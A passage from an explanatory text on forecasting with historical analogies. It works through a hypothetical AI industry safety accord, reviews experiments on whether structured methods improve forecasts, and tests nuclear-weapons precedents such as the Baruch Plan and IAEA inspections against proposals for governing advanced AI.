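Green and Armstrong's rule uses only the closest case, the commitments of 2023, so it predicts that the Accord will not improve conduct. The weighted share is (6 + 5) ÷ 28, or 39 percent. The small-sample estimate is (2 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 43 percent.

The last two figures are close only while the list stays the same. The table shows the effect of three changes to the list that a reasonable critic might make.

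| Version of the list | Closest case | Weighted share | Small-sample estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five cases | No | 39% | 43% |
| 2023 commitments dropped | Tie | 55% | 50% |
| 2023 commitments recoded as a success | Yes | 68% | 57% |
| INPO and later Responsible Care dropped | No | 0% | 20% |

If the closest case is removed, the two halves of Responsible Care, which had opposite outcomes, tie as the closest. Green and Armstrong broke ties by choosing the outcome with the most support from the expert's analogies. If support means total similarity, INPO breaks the tie and the forecast changes from no to yes. In Green and Armstrong's tests, the closest-case rule did slightly better than rules that combined all the analogies, but here its forecast depends entirely on one doubtful code.

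The last row matters most. INPO and the later Responsible Care both had some way to punish members, and King considers direct sanctions the most important condition for self-regulation to work. If he is right, the Accord lacks a cause that both successes needed. That difference is critical, so the two successes should come off the list instead of counting for about half with ratings of 5 or 6. Only three failures then remain, which makes the weighted share of successes 0 percent. That estimate is far too confident for three cases, and 20 percent is more sensible.

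The effective number of cases is 28² ÷ 170, or 4.6, but this is too high because many of the same chemical companies took part in both halves of Responsible Care. Counting the programme as a single case, with a rating of 6 and half a success, reduces the effective number to 3.6 and the weighted share to 36 percent.

A defensible range for the probability that the Accord will work is about 20 to 70 percent. The lower half seems better supported, because it is hardest to tell what the companies' own programme achieved in the two successful cases. Even with a range this wide, someone who is 95 percent sure that the Accord will work, or that it will fail, needs evidence that these precedents don't provide.

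The December 31 deadline for naming an auditor will soon provide direct evidence. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that all six companies will meet it if the Accord is going to improve conduct, and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. These figures are also illustrative. Starting from the small-sample estimate of 43 percent, the odds are 0.75. If all six meet the deadline, the odds rise to 0.75 × 0.9/0.6, or about 1.1, and the probability to 53 percent. If any company misses it, the odds fall to 0.75 × 0.1/0.4, or about 0.19, and the probability to 16 percent. Naming an auditor takes little effort, so meeting the deadline would be only weak evidence that the Accord will improve conduct, while missing it would be stronger evidence that it won't.

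News that an auditor had reported a serious fault and a company had postponed a release to fix it would be more informative. If such news is four times as likely when the Accord is working as when it is not, it would raise the probability of success from 43 percent to 75 percent. Forecasters should write down such figures before the news arrives, for the same reason that Alexander asked his question about swine flu in March. They should also avoid counting anything twice: the Accord's lack of penalties already affected the similarity ratings, so it cannot count again as evidence against success.

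### When to give no number

With no cases at all, the small-sample formula gives (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or 50 percent. That figure comes entirely from the imaginary success and failure the formula adds, so nobody should quote it as the chance that superintelligence will escape human control. The same is true when every case on the list has a critical difference. Adding a thousand remote cases, all harmless inventions, would lower the figure to about 0.1 percent without making it any better founded.

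A probability is also useless if the two sides would not agree afterwards on whether the event had happened. If the question had been whether the Accord would make AI "safer", its supporters could have claimed to be right by pointing to six newly hired auditors, and its critics by pointing to the next incident.

A probability is hardest to report when there are three or four usable precedents and they give a range like the one above. Readers tend to remember only the midpoint, and "45 percent" sounds like a measurement. But if the forecaster withholds a number, someone else may supply one, as Mathews did after Sencer's vague warning about swine flu. If officials have to act on a forecast, it is better to give them the range, the list of cases, and the one or two codes that change the range most. If nobody has to act yet, the forecaster can leave out the number and say which outcome the precedents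 favor and what evidence would settle the question.

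## Whether structured methods improve accuracy

When a forecaster rates five precedents and calculates a weighted share, other people can see how the forecaster reached the number, but it may still be wrong. To find out whether such methods improve accuracy, researchers have to have people use them on questions whose answers the researchers can check, then compare the results with *unaided judgment*, an expert's forecast made without any prescribed method.

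When Green and Armstrong searched for evidence in 2004, they found that hardly anyone had tested whether structured methods make forecasts from analogies more accurate. In the most relevant experiment they found, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 123 people how long they would need for a computer assignment. Most people were too optimistic, but those who had first thought of similar tasks were less so, and they were about twice as likely to finish within their own estimate. In a marketing study, by contrast, a system that predicted sales from past promotions did no better than an expert buyer.

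### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong therefore ran their own test. They described eight real conflicts in up to two pages each, disguised them where necessary, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. In one conflict, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from the government. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam unless it released more water.

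The researchers emailed descriptions of the conflicts to people likely to be experts on conflict or forecasting. Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others used structured analogies, and the outcome of the case each expert rated highest became that expert's forecast. The researchers excluded eight responses from experts who had recognised the conflict.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

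| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telecommunications takeover | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists' protest | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Sports players' pay | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| Supermarket sales deal | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Water dispute | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
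| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average of the eight | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time on average, barely better than choosing at random. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but their average was still only 46 percent. Green and Armstrong's 2007 journal article gives the same averages, and the more detailed breakdowns here come from their 2004 working paper.

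Experts who recalled at least two analogies forecast correctly 56 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who recalled only one. Forecasts were also more accurate when the analogy came from the expert's own life or that of someone close to them (49 percent correct) than when it came from a third party's account (37 percent). Experts who had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one were correct 60 percent of the time. But those who had worked as conflict specialists for five years or more did slightly worse than the rest.

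After rating their analogies, the experts also made their own predictions, 42 percent of which were correct. Of the 22 predictions that contradicted the expert's own analogies, 25 percent were correct, while the fixed rule would have been right for 45 percent. This is some reason to distrust a last-minute hunch that contradicts the analogies, but the difference is only about four forecasts.

Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that pooled all 210 analogies instead of using only each expert's closest one. One chose the outcome with the highest total similarity, much as a similarity-weighted share would. The four rules were right 39 or 40 percent of the time, which is better than unaided judgment but six or seven points worse than the closest-case rule. With only eight conflicts, that gap could easily be luck, but the results don't support the idea that more elaborate arithmetic produces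 better forecasts.

### How much the experiment proves

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random throughout. They sent equal numbers of each questionnaire to the first mailing list, but few people completed the more demanding ones. They then sent out mostly structured questionnaires, and finally asked for whichever combinations were still short of responses. They considered random assignment unnecessary because they wanted experts, not a representative sample, but the purpose of random assignment is to make the groups alike. People willing to spend half an hour writing down analogies may have been more interested in the conflicts or known more about them.

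Another problem is that Green and Armstrong counted forecasts as "unaided" when experts had received the structured questionnaire but could not think of any analogies. These made up 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts, including all eight in the water dispute. The largest gap in the table, 92 percent against 50, is therefore between experts who could recall a similar dispute and experts who could not, and the first group may just have known more about such disputes.

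The published figures allow a fairer comparison in the six conflicts for which some experts received the unaided questionnaire. Those experts averaged about 32 percent accuracy, compared with about 43 percent for everyone who received the structured questionnaire, including those who found no analogies. Most of the gain remains, so sorting experts by whether they found analogies does not explain it, although differences between the people who chose to answer each questionnaire still might.

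Green and Armstrong also reported a statistical test, with a probability of 0.04. It starts from the assumption that the method makes no difference, so that each of the eight gaps in the table could equally well have favoured the other side. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the eight gaps, and 11 of them give structured analogies an average lead at least as large as the real one:

11 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.04

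This is a one-tailed test, because it counts only results that favour the method. A two-tailed test also counts equally large results against it, which doubles the probability to about 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Green and Armstrong had predicted the direction, so their choice was defensible, but the evidence is borderline either way. Much of it also comes from two conflicts, the water dispute and the sports players' pay claim. Without them, the averages are 36 percent for structured analogies and 31 percent for unaided judgment.

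The 60 percent figure is even weaker. It comes from 23 forecasts, about three per conflict. In a conflict with three forecasts, changing one answer moves the overall average by four points. Green and Armstrong also divided the experts in several other ways, which made it more likely that some subgroup would do well by chance.

The result for two or more analogies is more credible because it is based on 44 forecasts. However, people who can recall several similar disputes probably know more about disputes, which may explain their accuracy. An expert who knows of only one case may therefore gain nothing from trying to think of a second.

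### Later tests

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested a simpler version on two government schemes in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. Fifty-five experts answered five questions, such as how many weeks it would take for half the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. Twenty used unaided judgment. Another twenty listed and rated analogies, then made the forecasts themselves instead of having the fixed rule produce them.

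The average error was 95 percent of the true value for unaided judgment and 87 percent with analogies, an improvement of 8.4 percent. Analogies made the forecasts worse on two of the five questions. The whole improvement depends on one question, whose answer was three and a half weeks. On that question, the less expert half of the unaided group missed by 12 weeks on average, while the more expert half missed by two and beat the people using analogies. Without that question, the average error is 65 percent for unaided judgment and 72 percent with analogies.

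For each answer, the experts also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the truth. The ranges contained it 38 percent of the time in the unaided group and 36 percent in the analogies group, so thinking of past cases did not reduce overconfidence here. A range derived from a handful of precedents should probably be much wider than feels natural.

Group discussion appeared to help far more. Five experts met for three hours, shared their analogies and agreed on forecasts with an average error of 43 percent, 54 percent lower than for unaided judgment. But this was a single group, and all five members had high expertise. Their individual forecasts before the discussion already had an average error of about 64 percent, so they had more than half of their advantage before they talked. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, experts who discussed the conflicts with other people did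 no better than those who worked alone.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tested forecasting methods on a disguised space mission. Business students predicted what share of the mission's five scientific objectives it would achieve by choosing one of five bands, so a random guess had a 20 percent chance of being right. They first answered unaided in five minutes. Two days later they spent fifteen minutes on analogies, and a week after the first session they met in groups.

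The success rates were 22.64 percent unaided, 27.27 percent with analogies and 57.14 percent in groups. These percentages correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53, 12 out of 44, and 4 out of 7, so the number of correct answers was probably the same in the first two sessions, and the rate rose because fewer students came to the second. The groups did better, but the students had had a week to think about the question, and they met with laptops and an internet connection. The test was also a single question about one mission, so it can't show much about a method.

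Litsiou and colleagues cite a much better result from the method's inventors. In 2018 Armstrong and Green reported that structured analogies had reduced forecast errors by an average of 40 percent across ten comparisons from three studies. The table compares the results above.

| Test | Unaided judgment | With analogies | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green and Armstrong, all forecasts | 32% correct | 46% correct | 21% |
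| Green and Armstrong, best subgroup | 32% correct | 60% correct | 41% |
| Nikolopoulos and colleagues, working alone | 95% average error | 87% average error | 8% |
| Nikolopoulos and colleagues, one discussion group | 95% average error | 43% average error | 54% |
| Litsiou and colleagues, working alone | 23% correct | 27% correct | 6% |
| Litsiou and colleagues, discussion groups | 23% correct | 57% correct | 45% |

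Only the discussion groups and the best subgroup reach a 40 percent reduction. For an expert working alone, 0 to 20 percent seems more realistic. The two later studies are also not fully independent, since Nikolopoulos worked on both.

### Training forecasters

Better evidence supports a related habit, looking for a reference class before making a forecast. It comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. Over four years, thousands of volunteers predicted events such as elections and ceasefires, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short training course.

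The tournament used the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that the course, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each year. That would have lowered an untrained group's average score from 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19. The gain is modest, but random assignment and the large number of forecasts make it far more trustworthy than the results from eight conflicts.

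The course taught people to look for comparison classes, its name for reference classes, and to start from their base rates. It also covered other techniques, such as averaging different estimates and reviewing past mistakes. Because the volunteers received all of this training together, the experiment cannot show how much the comparison classes contributed, a question Chang and colleagues left to later research.

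Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2021), in *Superforecasting Reality Check*, tried a smaller version with 314 experts over nine months. They found preliminary evidence that an extra 20 minutes of training increased the number of people who qualified as superforecasters. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) also concludes from the tournament that forecasting skill can partly be trained.

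The same review corrects a famous claim that the project's best amateurs had beaten professional intelligence analysts by 30 percent. The reviewers traced it to an unpublished study that had used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than to combine the analysts'. With the same method for both groups, the amateurs' lead shrank to 10 percent and was not statistically significant. How people combine forecasts can therefore matter more than who makes them. This is encouraging for anyone without access to superforecasters, because averaging several independent estimates takes little effort.

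### From known conflicts to advanced AI

Anyone who concludes from these experiments that structured methods will improve forecasts about AI is arguing by analogy, with the experiments as the source case. So we should ask why the methods worked in the experiments and whether the same causes are present in AI forecasting.

Structured analogies presumably helped because the experts knew of similar disputes and had some idea why they ended as they did. Many had been through a takeover or a pay negotiation themselves. No one has that kind of experience with the arrival of machines more capable than people, and those who cite the Manhattan Project or the conquest of Mexico know about them from books. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, analogies from third-party accounts produced correct forecasts only 37 percent of the time, not much better than unaided judgment.

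The experts also chose from a short list that contained the right answer. People who forecast the effects of AI have to write the list themselves and may leave out what actually happens. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) makes a similar point about forecasting tournaments, where organisers carefully write questions with a deadline and a clear answer. Doing well on such questions does not show that someone can handle a situation in which nobody is sure what to ask.

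Finally, Green and Armstrong scored only whether the chosen outcome was right, so their experiment can't show whether a probability calculated from analogies is accurate. The accuracy of probabilities matters more in the AI debate, where people disagree about whether a risk is 1 percent or 20 percent.

None of these differences suggests that structure makes forecasts about AI worse, but they weaken the case for expecting a gain as large as 14 percentage points. Structure also can't correct biased inputs, as Green and Armstrong's count of environmental alarms showed.

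### Forecasts over 25 years

Most tournament questions have answers within a year or two, while many questions about AI concern the next few decades. Long-range forecasts are hard to study because researchers have to wait so long to score them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and that looked up to 25 years ahead.

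The participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose countries where change was plausible, because it is easy to predict that a country like Iceland will not build a bomb. Three of the countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, declared themselves nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022.

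Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other participants. They also beat a formula that gave every country the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. When they put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Accuracy declined with time on both subjects, and errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders.

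The proliferation result suggests that knowledge of causes can improve on a base rate even over 25 years. A specialist would have known which countries had a weapons programme and which had abandoned one. It is less clear that anyone has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. The study was also small, with only 4 proliferation specialists among 13 participants in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997. Participants made about one judgment a minute on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of all answers were zero.

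Long horizons also make it easy to get the arithmetic wrong. If the chance of an event is *f* each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A constant risk of 1 percent a year compounds to about 63 percent over a century. Tetlock's participants usually raised their estimates for longer periods by less than compounding implies. Someone who gives one probability of an AI disaster by 2030 and another by 2100 can work out the yearly risk each implies and check whether they have a reason for any difference.

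A good forecasting record is least informative about catastrophes. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others at 13 percent. No such use occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if it had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. As long as a catastrophe has not happened, the best scores go to those who gave it the lowest probability, whether they were right about the danger or lucky. The same will apply to forecasts of human extinction from AI.

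### Scores on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than forecasts of catastrophe, and they have repeatedly been too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests between 2021 and 2023 to forecast AI performance on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Both AI experts and superforecasters predicted too little progress. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

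Much the same happened in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the sceptics from the adversarial collaboration had taken part. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Subject experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

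The same people who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did. A forecaster who had responded to the AI results by expecting faster change everywhere would have done even worse on these questions.

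Individual participants in the tournament did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat the trend formula. Extending the recent trend is therefore a sensible way to start on a question about AI benchmarks next year, and a historical analogy is useful only if it improves on that forecast. The tournament is evidence that these questions are hard, but it did not test whether structured analogies would help.

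Newer forecasts have had the same difficulty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so an increase that the forecasters expected to take about eight months had nearly happened in three weeks.

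The evidence on forecasting in general is more encouraging. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A method's average record across subjects may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs on AI.

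The Forecasting Research Institute compared the short-run accuracy of forecasters in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. We therefore cannot yet use forecasters' track records to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and those results may be more informative.

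AI may soon make it possible to test structured analogies properly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots scored almost the same as ten professional forecasters, and the difference was far from statistically significant. Researchers could have one bot answer thousands of open questions, using structured analogies in a random half of its attempts and no set method in the rest. This would avoid the main weaknesses of the 2004 experiment, which were its small number of conflicts and its self-selected groups. Researchers would still have to repeat a positive result with people, who may recall different cases and have more trouble sticking to a rule.

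## Worked check: nuclear weapons as a precedent for governing AI

No experiment has yet tested the whole check on a question about advanced AI. The next best thing is to apply it to a precedent that people already use and see whether their conclusions survive. "AI is like nuclear weapons" is the most popular candidate, but it contains no forecast, so the first job is to split it into claims that do. Three are common:

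1. Rivals reject controls that lock in a leader's advantage, as the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946.
2. An international body could verify limits on AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.
3. Governments should build advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

These claims draw on different decades and different causes, so one can be right while the others are wrong.

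### The Baruch Plan and the leader's advantage

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

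The order of the plan's steps favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Soviet Union would first have had to open its nuclear resources to a survey, while the United States would have handed over its bombs only at the end. The United States could therefore have learned what the Soviets had and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the plan required them to reveal both at once.

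Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made the opposite proposal, that all countries ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and punish violations under their own laws. The Americans would not consider it. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

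In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, summarised by Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. With an invented date, the full claim might read: "The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan because the plan would have kept it behind the United States. An AI treaty that preserved America's lead would also keep China behind. So if the United States proposes such a treaty before 2035, China will refuse it."

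Historians have several other explanations for the failure:

- Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the terms. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.
- Inspectors would have seen where to aim an attack on the Soviet programme, and foreigners with free access might have weakened a closed regime.
- The two countries were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.
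- By mid-1946 the American government had itself lost hope in the plan and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several of these causes might have been enough without the others. The failure is therefore weak evidence that rivals care strongly about a leader's advantage. Suppose rejection was 99 percent likely if they do, and still 90 percent likely if they don't, because of the other obstacles. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so someone who was 50 percent sure that rivals care strongly should move to about 52 percent. The two probabilities are illustrative, but any figures that reflect Stalin's determination will give a similar result.

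The Soviets' specific objections are better evidence than their refusal. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. These objections could have been excuses, but Wallace, who had no reason to make excuses for Stalin, found the same fault with the plan.

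One difference between 1946 and the present strengthens the claim about AI, and another weakens it. A country gains little from more bombs once it can reliably retaliate, but nobody has found a point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a follower that agreed to a freeze might give up more with AI than with bombs. However, Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb or an arms race very much, whereas a government that feared losing control of its own AI might prefer second place in a slow race to first place in a fast one. Neither difference is critical, though the second could become so.

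Other cases are mixed. Suppose the inclusion rule covers every case in which a leading military power offered a capable rival a limit that would keep the leader ahead. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of American battleship tonnage, partly because the United States promised not to build new fortifications on most of its western Pacific islands, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. In 1963 China denounced a treaty banning most nuclear tests as a way to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year.

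The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty looks like a much bigger exception, because it let five countries keep the bomb and denied it to every other member. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes an earlier forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of the eight (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) joined the treaty and never built one. But Australia, Japan and Germany were American allies under American protection. India, which had no such protection, refused to join and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The claim therefore depends heavily on being limited to rivals.

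People cite the Baruch Plan to serve their own aims. Guerreschi, who runs a coalition that wants a "Baruch Plan for AI", points out that Truman's government proposed the original on the day Donald Trump was born. This is a good way to interest Trump, but it has no bearing on whether a similar treaty would work. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international controls on AI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends making it easier for them to do so. A government that dislikes a proposed treaty can just as easily cite lock-in as a reason to refuse it. It is fair to ask all of them what they would have said if Stalin had accepted the plan. Many who now treat his refusal as a guide to how China would respond would probably have called his acceptance a special case, because the countries involved were exhausted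 wartime allies.

The claim is plausible, but mostly for reasons that don't depend on what happened in 1946. The Baruch Plan better supports a narrower lesson, that the weaker side will see a proposal as a trap if it has to reveal its secrets before the stronger side gives anything up.

### Inspecting chips the way inspectors check uranium

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). To judge whether such a body could verify anything, we need to know how the IAEA does it.

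Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors then check the declarations, much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, it should have 105. If inspectors find 97, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Real measurements are less exact, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and samples.

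The method works only for material that somebody has declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that no country has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under these standard safeguards. Countries that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the standard inspections missed the programs of six: Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia and South Korea. None of the six got a bomb, though Iraq came close. In the seventh, North Korea, inspectors discovered that the government had processed more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea then left the treaty and built a bomb.

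Foreign intelligence, bombing, war and diplomatic pressure stopped some programmes, and governments gave up others, so detection alone did not decide the outcome. An AI inspectorate's effect would depend just as much on what governments did with its reports.

After the Iraqi failure, countries negotiated stronger agreements that let inspectors visit many more places at short notice. Baker finds no known major failure under this system, but hardly any country has tested it. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while under the stronger rules, and inspectors found traces of its undeclared work. Even so, for 60 of the 132 countries with such agreements in 2021, the IAEA had not finished judging whether they were hiding anything.

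### Baker's case and the critics

Baker argues that states could verify some limits on AI in a similar way. His argument covers only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, and only verification through on-chip mechanisms that record or restrict the chips' use. Inspectors would check that declared chips were present and that nobody had tampered with them.

For each likely objection, he then looks for a nuclear system that overcame a problem at least as difficult. Companies will not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly every country disclosed its nuclear energy sites, and the two superpowers told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Inspections cost money, but he roughly estimates that they would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear material. Nobody has the legal authority to inspect AI chips, but nuclear inspectors also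 began with limited powers, and every strong system grew out of a weaker one. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s because it feared spies, then accepted them for medium-range missiles in 1987.

Baker uses the analogy carefully, naming what has to be true for each comparison to hold. He also says that a secure, affordable way to check chips without exposing a company's data is still missing, as is a first, incomplete inspection system that states could expand in a crisis. He concludes that the problem would become manageable after this work, not that it is manageable now.

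The critics focus on nuclear material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But Girish Sastry and colleagues noted, in a paper that Hatz reviews, that chips emit no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to find than hidden nuclear material.

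Governing a model is harder after training. The finished model is a file of *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

| | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How a country gets them | Large, specialised plants | A few foreign suppliers, or its own chip industry | A large training run, or a copy of someone else's file |
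| Signs of a hidden stock | Radiation and stray particles | Electricity use and heat, if there are many chips | None |
| What the owner has after a theft | Less than before | Less than before | As much as before |
| What a thief still needs | A working bomb design | Software, data and skilled people | Enough chips to run the model |

Comparing inventories over time, as nuclear inspectors do, would not reveal the theft of model weights. A company could have one copy in January and one in December even if a spy had made a thousand more.

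The nearest nuclear equivalent is a stolen bomb design, which spies can also copy. But a design is the cheap part of a bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the Americans spent about 80 percent of their bomb budget on the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, chiefly to produce uranium and plutonium, and only 8 percent on research and the Los Alamos laboratory. A country that stole the plans still had to build the plants, whereas someone who steals weights already has the product of the expensive training run.

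This difference is critical to any attempt to stop finished models from spreading, but not to a limit on training new ones. Germs are a better comparison for copying, since a thief who steals a few can grow more. That precedent is discouraging, because the 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union violated it for two decades. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is dangerous, takes substantial resources to acquire and relies on physical assets that people can monitor, while dangerous AI that is easy to get may need rules closer to those for genetic engineering.

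Two further differences weaken the case for verifying training. Secret bomb programmes took years, which gave other countries time to discover what inspectors had missed, but a training run can finish in months. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, so a limit that catches every dangerous run today may miss some later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed treaty proposal that relies on tracking chips, concedes that new development methods could make the treaty less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

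Some critics, however, make nuclear control sound simpler than it was. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union could not quickly exploit the poorer ore it had. The Soviets tested a bomb four years later. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on the IAEA, the historian Röhrlich also disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated that boundary, and most later crises were quarrels about where it lay. Governments also adopted the inspections they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones available.

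According to Röhrlich's history, President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 partly to make nuclear technology respectable despite its dangers and to draw attention away from weapons. The head of an AI company who calls for an IAEA for AI could benefit in the same way, because an inspectorate in the distant future makes the product sound both powerful and under control. That is a reason to ask what the company would accept in the meantime. This possible motive doesn't affect Baker's argument, which depends on facts about chips and inspectors.

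### A Manhattan Project for AI

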